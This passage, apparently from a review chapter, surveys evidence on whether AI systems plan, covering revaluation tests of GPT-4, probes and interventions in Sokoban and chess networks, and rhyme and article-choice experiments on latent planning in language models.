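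Changing the task gives more protection. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap, so that A begins to lead mostly to b. The rule "after a win in b, choose B" then gives the wrong answer, while a planner that has noticed the change picks A. This defeats a fixed habit for the same reason the link swap does.

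### CogEval and the language models of 2023

Momennejad and colleagues turned the revaluation tests into text for language models as part of CogEval, a general procedure for testing cognitive abilities. A typical prompt describes a lobby with doors to rooms 1 and 2. One route ends at a chest with 10 dollars and the other at a chest with 50. The next message changes something further along the routes. It might raise the smaller prize to 100 dollars or swap the rooms that rooms 3 and 4 lead to. The model must then say which door it would choose from the lobby.

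The researchers used six maps and described the places as rooms, people or objects. They ran each prompt 30 times at each setting on OpenAI's models. GPT-4, the strongest of them, averaged 0.67 when rewards changed, 0.60 when links changed and 0.55 when the usual route was blocked. It scored 0.58 when it had to find the most valuable route and nothing had changed.

GPT-4 did about as well after a change as without one, but this doesn't establish that it adapted. A system that kept repeating its old answers should have done much worse. However, the averages cover different maps, and the map had a large effect on the scores. The averages also don't show whether the model's first choice was right. In the six-room example, a system that wrongly starts in room 2 and never changes that choice passes both the reward test and the link test. Only problems that the system solved before the change should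 count.

Among the changed tasks, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.21) on those in which a new reward calls for different choices along the way. People also found this kind of change difficult, but the similarity may be a coincidence, since GPT-4 could also fail at planning tasks in which nothing had changed.

Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had no ready-made ability to plan, and their best evidence comes from the larger maps. On maps made of dense clusters of rooms, GPT-4 could list which rooms were connected but often invented connections or went in circles. It failed all 30 attempts to find the shortest path to a room one cluster away at the least random setting, and succeeded at most 10% of the time at other settings. They note that the prompt for the small maps already includes every route, so a model only has to change one step of a route it has just read.

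A program built around GPT-4 did better on some of these tasks. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) divided the work among several copies of the model, which proposed moves, rejected illegal ones, predicted the next room and estimated the distance to the goal. The combined system beat every alternative they tried when a route was blocked, but only matched the better alternatives when rewards changed. This fits the idea that adapting to a changed reward is easier because the routes stay the same.

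Results for GPT-4 are weak evidence about current models. The most relevant recent evidence is from *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, in which Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) studied 11 open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They gave the models pairs of statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", then asked how Alice and Carol were related. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually work out the relationship, even with invented names.

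Qin and colleagues found that the models mostly stored each relationship as a separate link and combined the links when a question required it. Such a model stores no finished route that a changed link could make outdated, so it is closer to the planner than to the successor representation. But the experiment involved only three people and two links at a time, and it was not a revaluation test. A model that reliably combines two links might still fail to find a route through a map of 15 rooms.

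### Systems that have a model and still fail

A system can have a world model and still fail a revaluation test. According to Momennejad and colleagues, earlier researchers tested three AI agents that learn a model of their environment (Dreamer v2, MuZero and PlaNet) and found that they could not adapt flexibly when rewards changed. These agents include MuZero, which searches with its model before it moves.

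Such an agent may fail because its model does not reflect the change. In the six-room example, the tester can check this by starting the system in the middle rooms. If the system hasn't learned that room 4 is now better than room 3, its choice between rooms 1 and 2 is uninformative. If it has learned this and still chooses room 1, it has failed to connect the change to the earlier choice, which is the ability the test is meant to measure.

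The system may also have lost older knowledge while learning the change, because training a network on new examples can alter its responses to other inputs. Also asking where room 1 leads helps check for this. It is best to ask these questions after the main test, since asking them earlier would remind the system of the links it needs.

### When the whole map is in the prompt

A rat at a lever has to rely on what it stored during training, but a language model in a test like CogEval's has the original map, the old rewards and the change in its context when it answers, so it can solve the problem from the beginning. This makes the test a first-attempt problem with a correction in the middle. A correct answer cannot show that the model has overcome a learned value for room 1, because it never learned one from reward.

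It can still be useful. A model that repeats its earlier answer despite the correction is probably copying from the conversation or failing to trace the consequences. But if the tester wants to know what the model stores and how it uses it, the information has to arrive in stages, and some of it has to disappear. Testers have several ways to do this:

- They can scatter the map. If each link is a separate statement, in random order and mixed with unrelated text, no complete route appears anywhere for the model to copy. The model can still see every link, so this makes the test harder without removing the main difficulty.
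- They can replace the map with notes. The model reads the original description and writes a short summary before it knows what will change. The tester then deletes everything except the summary, announces the change and asks for a choice.
- They can put the map into the network itself. With an open model, the tester can train it on complete trips through the rooms, then train it further on trips that begin in rooms 3 and 4 after a swap. The final question mentions only rooms 1 and 2. This is the closest equivalent to the animal experiments, though it needs access to the model's weights.

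The notes show what kind of information the model kept. "Start in room 1" is a stored value in words. "Room 1 leads to 5, room 2 leads to 6" resembles the successor representation, and it is enough for a reward swap but not for a link swap. A list of every link is a map. A model that notes only where to start and then fails may still be able to plan, because its notes omit the links it needed. To find out, the tester could give it a full list of links and repeat the test.

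A delay alone is a much weaker test of memory for a language model than for an animal. Ten pages of unrelated text between the map and the question may make the map harder to find, but the model does not have to remember the map as long as it remains in the prompt. A delay is a real test of memory only when the tester removes the earlier text or when the system has to act over so many steps that the text no longer fits in its context window.

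If the map was trained into the network, the tester can ask the model to choose with and without written reasoning. A model that answers correctly only when it writes may be planning in its written output, recalling the links one at a time and joining them there. If it answers correctly without writing, it either joined the links internally or had already adjusted its choice during the extra training. To tell these two apart, the tester can skip the extra training and announce the swap in the final question, so the network can't adjust beforehand.

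## Looking inside networks that play games

Solving unfamiliar puzzles on the first attempt doesn't establish that a network plans. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban using only reward, without giving it a world model or a search program. It learned from relatively little data, handled different numbers of boxes and solved more levels when it had extra time to compute, all of which they expected of a planner. But the network could also have learned many rules of thumb, such as never pushing a box into a corner with no target. Extra time could help such a network too, because information would have longer to spread across the board before the next move.

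Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. Their procedure amounts to a standard of evidence with three steps:

- A probe finds the plan. The tester trains it to read future moves from the network's activity. A powerful probe could work out the moves by itself, so the tester also trains one on the bare board, or on a network with random weights, and checks that it does much worse.
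- The plan forms before the action. The tester reads the activity repeatedly while the network computes. A plan under construction should start incomplete, grow, and change when a route turns out to be blocked.
- Altering the plan alters the action as predicted. The tester overwrites part of the plan and checks whether the system follows the new version. Any damage to a network may change its behaviour, so the tester also tries random changes of the same size.

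In the seven-room maze, a probe might read the route "3, 6, 7" from a network still in room 1. If the tester overwrites "3" with "2" and the network goes to room 2, the stored route guides its choice. If it goes to room 3 anyway, the probe may have found something the network doesn't use.

### Reading future moves in Sokoban

Each Sokoban level is 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board, which makes it easy to guess where the network might store information about a particular square.

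Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the player will next push a box off it and the side from which the player will next step onto it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. The researchers could label the squares only after the game ended, because the correct labels depend on what the network goes on to do.

For each possible answer k, a probe has a list of 32 weights, wₖ. It multiplies them by the 32 numbers at the square, g, and adds up the results to get a score:

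score(k) = wₖ · g

The answer with the highest score wins. Five answers need only 160 weights, so the probe is unlikely to be solving the level itself.

On most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always gave it would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses. By this measure, probes reading the network did far better than probes reading only the board. Giving the probes the eight neighbouring squares as well helped the board probes considerably but barely helped the network probes. The network's representation of each square evidently already included information from elsewhere on the board.

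In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar probes on hard levels that a greedy player cannot solve. The F1 score was 86.4% for the direction of box pushes and 72.3% for the player's movements. The box probe could predict more than 90% of pushes 50 moves in advance.

### Watching the plan grow

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though some routes had gaps. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, a direct but impossible route appeared first, and a longer one that worked later replaced it. In others, the network switched a box to a different target.

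The researchers chose these examples, but a measurement over 1,000 games supports them. For this measurement, the researchers made the player stand still for the first five turns, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers. The F1 scores rose over those runs, so the plan got closer to what the network eventually did.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra turns also raised the network's success rate by 4.7%, and helped more on levels with longer solutions. On levels that the network solved only with the extra turns, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early when it didn't have them. This fits the idea that it was acting before its plan was complete.

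The network also got extra time to plan on its own, by walking in circles, even though every move carries a small penalty. Its plan improved by 0.96 percentage points of F1 per move during the circles, compared with 0.60 for other moves at similar points in a game. Making the player stand still for six turns at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained versions with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, waiting replaced many of the circles. A score based on the number of actions, like the one in ARC-AGI-3, would penalise this circling as if it were trial and error.

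### Overwriting the plan

A probe's weights can also be used to change the plan. To make the network represent answer k at a square, Bush and colleagues added the weights to the activity there:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers built levels in which the player, or a box, could take a short route or a long one. The network normally took the short one. They changed the network's activations by adding a vector for "never" along the short route and a vector for a direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these results with those from adding random vectors of similar size.

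| Layer altered | Player's route: probe weights | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results had standard deviations of up to 38 points across repetitions, so the result for boxes in the first layer is not very convincing, but the results in the third layer are. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest of the plan. A network that responded to each square separately would be less likely to do that.

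These levels were hand-built and fairly simple. Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise intervention on ordinary hard levels, at arbitrary points in the game. They also tested probes that predicted which box the network would move next and which target it would fill next. The table shows how accurate each probe was and how often intervening to change its prediction changed the player's action to match.

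| What the probe reads | F1 score | Success per change | Success with any of several changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of player's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A probe can evidently read information well even when changing that information has little effect. The next-box probe had a higher F1 score than the probe for the player's moves, but changing its answer worked about one time in 18.

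For box pushes, the last column counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. The researchers added this measure because the network seemed to follow a changed plan only when the push would not obviously trap the box. That pattern would be good evidence that the network evaluates consequences, but the 82.5% success rate doesn't establish it. Three independent tries with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time. The researchers suggest the failures could also be due to their changing only one square and leaving the rest of the old plan in place.

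### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later explained, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, why some probes had so little effect. They found that the network stores its plan in a simpler form than the probes suggested. Each of the three layers has 32 numbers per square, which they call channels, for a total of 96. In many channels, a high value at a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. The earlier probes had also given weight to channels that only tended to be active at the same time as these.

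Of the 96 channels, 59 carried parts of a route. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier moves, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3%. Directly changing the player's movement channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The remaining attempts failed because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. This is probably also why Bush and colleagues could redirect the player so reliably, since their levels gave it a long walk.

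The connections between channels show how the network extends its plan. One set copies activity that means "push right" one square to the right, where the push would take the box. Another set extends the plan backward from the targets. These connections contain part of the transition function, even though nobody trained the network to predict the next state.

Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and cancel it, so that another route can take over. When two routes need different pushes from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. On a test level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one suppressed the other within about two moves. Cutting the connections between the competing channels left both routes active.

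This resembles search from both ends, but whether it counts as search depends on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search, because they found no sign that it gives each complete plan a value and picks the highest. The 2025 study doesn't show the network doing this either. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, not because the network stores their length. Still, the network plans as defined here, and performs a simple form of internal search, because alternative routes compete before the player acts and learned knowledge of what a push does determines which routes are possible.

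This process would be hard to detect by checking whether computation grows with the number of alternatives, which is how search can be detected in written reasoning. The network updates every square at once, so the time it needs should depend more on the length of the route than on the number of alternatives. That may be why the extra time a level required did not correlate with the number of states that A*, a standard guided search algorithm, examined on that level.

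### Future moves in a chess network

Sokoban researchers could follow a plan over many moves, but a chess network that chooses a move in a single pass must do any looking ahead between its first and last layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network behind Leela Chess Zero with its search program switched off. The network has 15 layers and is about as strong as the chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without explicit search. Like the Sokoban network, it keeps separate activity for each square.

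The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500. They removed puzzles that a much weaker network could solve, since those might not require looking ahead, and puzzles that Leela got wrong, since it might then be following a different line of play. In one remaining puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' turns. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

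To test this, the researchers made a small change to each board, such as adding a pawn, that ruined the best move but barely affected the weaker network's answer. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activity of one square in one layer from the run on the changed board into the run on the original. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela assigns to the best move.

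Copying the activity of the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square lowered them by only 0.55, enough to cut a probability from 50% to 37%.

The researchers also traced how this information reaches the first move. One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often links the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting that link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads link squares according to how a particular piece moves, such as squares a knight's move apart. When the researchers blocked the links that would show what the piece could do after the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. This is the best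 evidence that Leela works out consequences, because a recalled sequence could include the rook move but would be less likely to depend on what the rook attacks from h4.

A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. But this result covers only about one in 40 of the original puzzles. Leela solves all of these, and each has a single best line. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. That was true of 47% before the selection, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The study therefore shows that Leela can look ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary games.

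The Leela study also meets the third step of the standard less fully than the Sokoban studies do. Removing information about the future made the right move less likely, but the researchers did not insert information about a different future and predict which move Leela would then choose.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not say whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, selected 609 positions where Leela was almost evenly divided between two good lines. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This comes closer to the third step, because a system that compares the two lines should shift that way.

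Cruz also found effects of the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh, which is the player's fourth turn. Probes could decode the seventh move only slightly better than chance. The effects depended heavily on the kind of position and were strongest when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the player's next move went elsewhere. The same pattern appeared one turn later in the sequence, so Leela may reuse one mechanism for different distances into the future.

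The opponent's moves are harder to explain. Probes could read them, but disrupting their squares had little direct effect. A planner needs to know how the opponent will reply, though the replies in these puzzles may have been too obvious for the disruption to matter. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The results depend on a few types of position, which is a good reason for that caution.

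### When look-ahead does not decide the move

Even a working look-ahead mechanism may not control the network's choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed the activity of each of Leela's layers into its output stage to see which move it would choose if the later layers added nothing. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but another move ranked first by the end. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

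An early layer could have ranked the right move first by luck, since each puzzle gives it many chances. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first just before the final layer's last processing step. Look-ahead also seemed to work much as it does in solved puzzles. The third move's square had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

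Most of the moves the network rejected were risky. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network has learned a general preference for safety, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. They tested this by shifting the activity in the second-to-last layer so that Leela gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered the correct solution in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

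The recovery is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it may overstate how often look-ahead had already found the answer. Most of these puzzles reward aggressive play, so any push towards aggression should help. In a more general set of puzzles, the network with the same change solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The gap between these figures supports the idea that Leela had found a solution and then overridden it. The change also made the network solve 519 puzzles that it had previously failed, and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

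The training target doesn't seem to be at fault. Leela's policy network learns to imitate the results of a search program, and when the researchers ran that program on the forgotten puzzles, it favoured the right move in 99.4% of them. The last layer also improves Leela's play overall. Without it, Leela's rating in a tournament between layers fell from 2268 to 1670.

A planning mechanism can therefore find the right answer without controlling the system's choice. A tester who saw only Leela's moves would think it had failed to see two moves ahead in the forgotten puzzles, but one who had only the evidence of look-ahead would expect Leela to solve them. Reporting how often the output follows the mechanism, and on which kinds of problem, is safer than reporting only that the mechanism exists.

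### What a failed search for a plan would mean

If researchers look inside a network and find no plan, they may have looked for the wrong thing. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but not their findings. The best system recovered 75.8% of the findings on average, though it missed the finding that the network plans from both ends. The other systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, apparently because early on they chose unsuitable features to probe for. A human team that made the same choice could easily have concluded that the network had no plan.

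The successful runs provide little independent confirmation of the original study. Chung worked on both papers, and although the agents had no web access, their underlying models are recent enough that their training data could have included the 2025 paper.

### Whether the results extend beyond one game

Several results suggest that the Sokoban findings extend beyond one network. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of route channels and connections in four more networks they trained separately. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment. Sokoban and chess are unusually convenient to study because each square of the board has its own place in the network, so a plan could be much harder to find in a task without a board.

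The Sokoban network's method extends to some levels unlike those it trained on. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its output stage so it could handle boards of any size. It then solved 221 of 486 levels within the usual size limits, but only 64 of 484 levels that exceeded those limits in both width and height. In the later study, they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level.

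Changing the rules would be a harder test. What the network has learned about pushing boxes is fixed in its connections, and there is no way to tell it that boxes now slide two squares. It would presumably keep planning for the old rules until further training changed those connections. Cruz proposes a similar test for Leela, using chess with slightly different rules. If Leela still looked ahead under those rules, that would be much stronger evidence against learned patterns than finding look-ahead in another ordinary chess puzzle.

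## Looking inside language models

Language models have no board on which researchers can look for a plan, but they can use rhyme instead, because they know roughly where an important later word will come. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The couplet alone doesn't show whether the model settled on "rabbit" first and chose the other words to lead up to it, or wrote "His hunger was like a starving" without having chosen an ending and then picked a word that made sense and rhymed.

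### Choosing "rabbit" before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call the second process improvisation, and they expected to find it. They used a transcoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activity as 30 million features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a topic. The researchers could trace which features contributed to an output and then turn those features up or down in the model itself.

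In the tracing, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline character between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them, and they later helped produce the final "rabbit".

A transcoder copies the model imperfectly, so this was only a hypothesis. The researchers tested it with three interventions:

- They suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline. The model then tended to end with "habit" and changed the rest of the line to suit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".
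- They injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.
- They varied the position of the intervention, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green" at one token after another. It affected the last word only at the newline. If the model had chosen its rhyme at the last moment, intervening just before the rhyme should have worked best.

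As in the Sokoban network, the evidence is a plan that exists before the action and changes the action when altered. It is less systematic, though. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan. They also chose their case studies from the successes of a method that gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, because Anthropic has released neither the model's weights nor the transcoder.

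### Forward and backward planning

The couplet experiment supports two separate claims, which Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turn into a definition. A model plans without writing its plan down if it has an internal representation of a later word or idea that does both of these things:

- It causes the model to produce that word or idea later. This is forward planning.
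- It causes the model to write a context that the word fits. This is backward planning, because the model works back from the ending to the steps before it.

A model can represent a word early and use that representation to write it later, without the representation affecting the words in between. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the early representation didn't affect that word. In the carrot couplet, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues traced the earlier word "like" partly to the "rabbit" features, which promoted comparisons such as "like a".

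### Why predicting a later word is not enough

Many earlier studies looked for planning by training a probe to predict a future word from a model's current activity. Hanna and Ameisen object that a model can be predictable without planning. Suppose a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe that reads the model's activity at 4 can learn to predict that the number three steps later will be 10. But the model only has to add 2 each time, and it may not represent 10 until it gets there.

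Even an intervention could mislead a tester here. If the tester changes the model's representation of 4 to 8, every later number changes too, because each follows from the one before. The tester has changed the starting point of the calculation, not a plan for its end, but the result looks like forward planning. Such a calculation is harder to mistake for backward planning, which requires the early representation to change the intermediate steps so that they suit a particular ending.

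Real models also contain information about future words that they don't seem to use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the rhyme at the end of a couplet from a model's activity at the newline, on average eight tokens earlier. The probes did far better in couplets than probes looking eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. The newline probes also beat probes that read activity at the first token of the second line, by 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3 model and 38 in the largest.

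Ma and Rui then ran each model on two couplets with different rhymes and copied the newline activity from one run into the other. In Gemma-3-27B, the copied rhyme appeared in 63% of the completed lines at the best layer. This estimate is rough (95% interval: 48% to 78%) because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same change had almost no effect, although probes could predict the rhyme from the newline activity in both. Copying the activity at the first line's last word did change their rhymes. In these two models, the newline may collect information about that word that the rest of the network doesn't use.

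In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, information about the rhyme moves from the last word of the first line to the newline. Up to about layer 30, altering the activity at the last word redirects the rhyme, and after that altering the activity at the newline does. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. Replacing the output of the top one, two or three had almost no effect, but replacing all five redirected 46% of the lines. In a stricter test, they replaced only the part of the heads' output that came from the rhyme word. This redirected 57% of the lines, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing all the activity at the newline.

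### "An" before "accountant"

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a much shorter test of planning than writing a couplet. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it needs some information about the noun to choose the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

Of their 458 descriptions, 105 call for "an". A model that always writes "a" would therefore be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. The two smallest models did always write "a". The middle-sized models did better, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time.

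In that model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Switching the "accountant" features off made the correct article less likely. When the researchers multiplied the strength of these features by five in examples that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they evidently had part of the mechanism, but it wasn't active strongly or often enough. Boosting random features had no such benefit.

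A model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case choosing the article is just starting to write it. Hanna and Ameisen address this objection with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue "is 1", since it is less plausible that a model stores "is 1 dog" as one unit. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose the right verb. Smaller ones could do the subtraction but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they either worked out the number too late or failed to use it when choosing the verb.

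Even the larger models plan inconsistently. In a Spanish version, which required choosing between "el" and "la" before a noun, no model got more than about 60% of the "la" cases right, and few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each common situation instead of learning one general mechanism.

*What's the plan?* reports a similar effect in a much wider range of models, 23 in total, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers asked questions that suggested a particular noun, such as "eye" or "heart". They then used steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a network's activity, to push the model towards the other noun. They steered only at the question mark, yet in every model the share of answers with "a" or "an" shifted to suit the new noun.

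This is consistent with the finding that only the largest Qwen-3 model in Hanna and Ameisen's test was reliable, because a shift in the right direction is a lower standard than choosing correctly most of the time. Steering can also make a weak signal strong enough to affect the output, as boosting the "accountant" features did. Steering therefore shows that a model can use information about a later word, but not how often it does so without steering.

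### Rhymes in open models

The researchers behind *What's the plan?* also steered couplets. They collected 1,050 first lines from ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and computed a steering pattern for each pair of families:

pattern = 1.5 × (average activity for the new rhyme − average activity for the old rhyme)

Researchers steered language models towards a new rhyme by intervening at a single position near the end of the first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

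To test whether the words before the rhyme already led towards it, the researchers deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. In all 23 models, the word supplied belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering also led to the rhyme they were steered towards about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. This is good evidence for some backward planning, because the line that set the rhyme was no longer in the model's input.

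The change of rhyme is weaker evidence for forward planning than it seems. In most of the models, steering was much more effective at the last word of the first line, which determines the rhyme, than at the newline. Newline steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. If steering makes the network process "wing" as if it were "night", even a model that chooses its rhyme at the last moment will end with "-ight", because it will use the altered word to find the rhyme. As with the counting model, the intervention may have changed the information the model was working from rather than a choice it had already made.

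Hanna and Ameisen's work on Qwen-3 describes how such a late choice can happen. As the model nears the end of the second line, features that signal the end of a line become active and cause it to retrieve the sound it has to match from the end of the first line. When the researchers replaced the sound features there, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without this change, they rhymed correctly in about 60% of couplets.

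Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, but they found little backward planning. They compared two versions of the second line, one written with steering and one without, and removed the last word from each. If the models had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more likely after the steered line than after the other. With steering still on, the models were equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either version.

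This result seems to conflict with the regeneration test in *What's the plan?*, which also included Qwen3 models. The most likely explanation is that the models had different cues in the two tests. The regeneration test removed the first line, so any hint of the rhyme had to come from the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the model, and these strong cues could have hidden a small contribution from the earlier words of the second line. Both results would make sense if the model slightly favours words that suit the rhyme when it writes the second line, but does not build the line around a particular ending.

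Some of the planning in Qwen-3 covers only a short phrase. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers turned on such features in ordinary children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But the effect was sensitive to steering strength, and most couplets had no such feature.

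### The disagreement over small models

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wanted a definition that would apply to any task. Suppose that a model is about to write one word and will write a target word some way after it. They say that it is planning for the target if an internal feature meets two conditions:

- Future-token encoding: the target is among the words that the feature most strongly promotes.
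- Precursor influence: suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next word and at least one word between it and the target, and the target no longer appears.

Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The line rhymes, but no feature met both conditions. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only when the model reached that word. Until then, the model had separate features for the sound of "had to grab it" and for the idea of compulsion in it, and these seem to have combined at the end.

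The same model did appear to plan when it wrote code. Of 60 short Python tasks that it could solve, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the rest neither label. In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma after the list's name. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, never wrote the sorting rule, and failed the task.

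The model had also received extra training to follow instructions. The version without this training solved all 11 of the improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. If the two kinds of task were equally hard for it, a split this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. Nainani and colleagues found signs of planning in the untrained version too, sometimes towards the wrong target. They conclude that training to follow instructions refines planning but doesn't create it.

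Some of the planning labels may be wrong. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the earliest feature that met both conditions promoted the "2" in the formula, and it was active in the first layer at the word "find". These models read from left to right, so if the task said "find the n-th tetrahedral number", the activity at "find" could not depend on which kind of number the user wanted and could hardly be a plan to use that formula. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features meet both conditions even though most of the words they promote are unrelated to the task. Suppressing such a feature could change the program for reasons other than removing a plan.

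The position of an intervention can be equally misleading. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) injected a feature for a new rhyme into Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and it worked only at the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme. The paper first reported this as a replication of Anthropic's result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the injection also worked at only one position, but a correction three months later withdrew the comparison with the newline. A change at the end of the prompt can alter the next word directly, so the result is compatible with improvisation.

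A later study, Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), let four small models write the whole line. Injecting a rhyme word at the newline usually made it the first word of the line (703 of 720 samples in one comparison) and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin then stopped using features and copied all of the newline's activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This produced the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with four when nothing was copied. The result is convincing for these models because it doesn't depend on a transcoder finding the right features.

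### Definition, model and method

The studies of couplets tested different models and asked for different things:

| Study | Models | What researchers changed or measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
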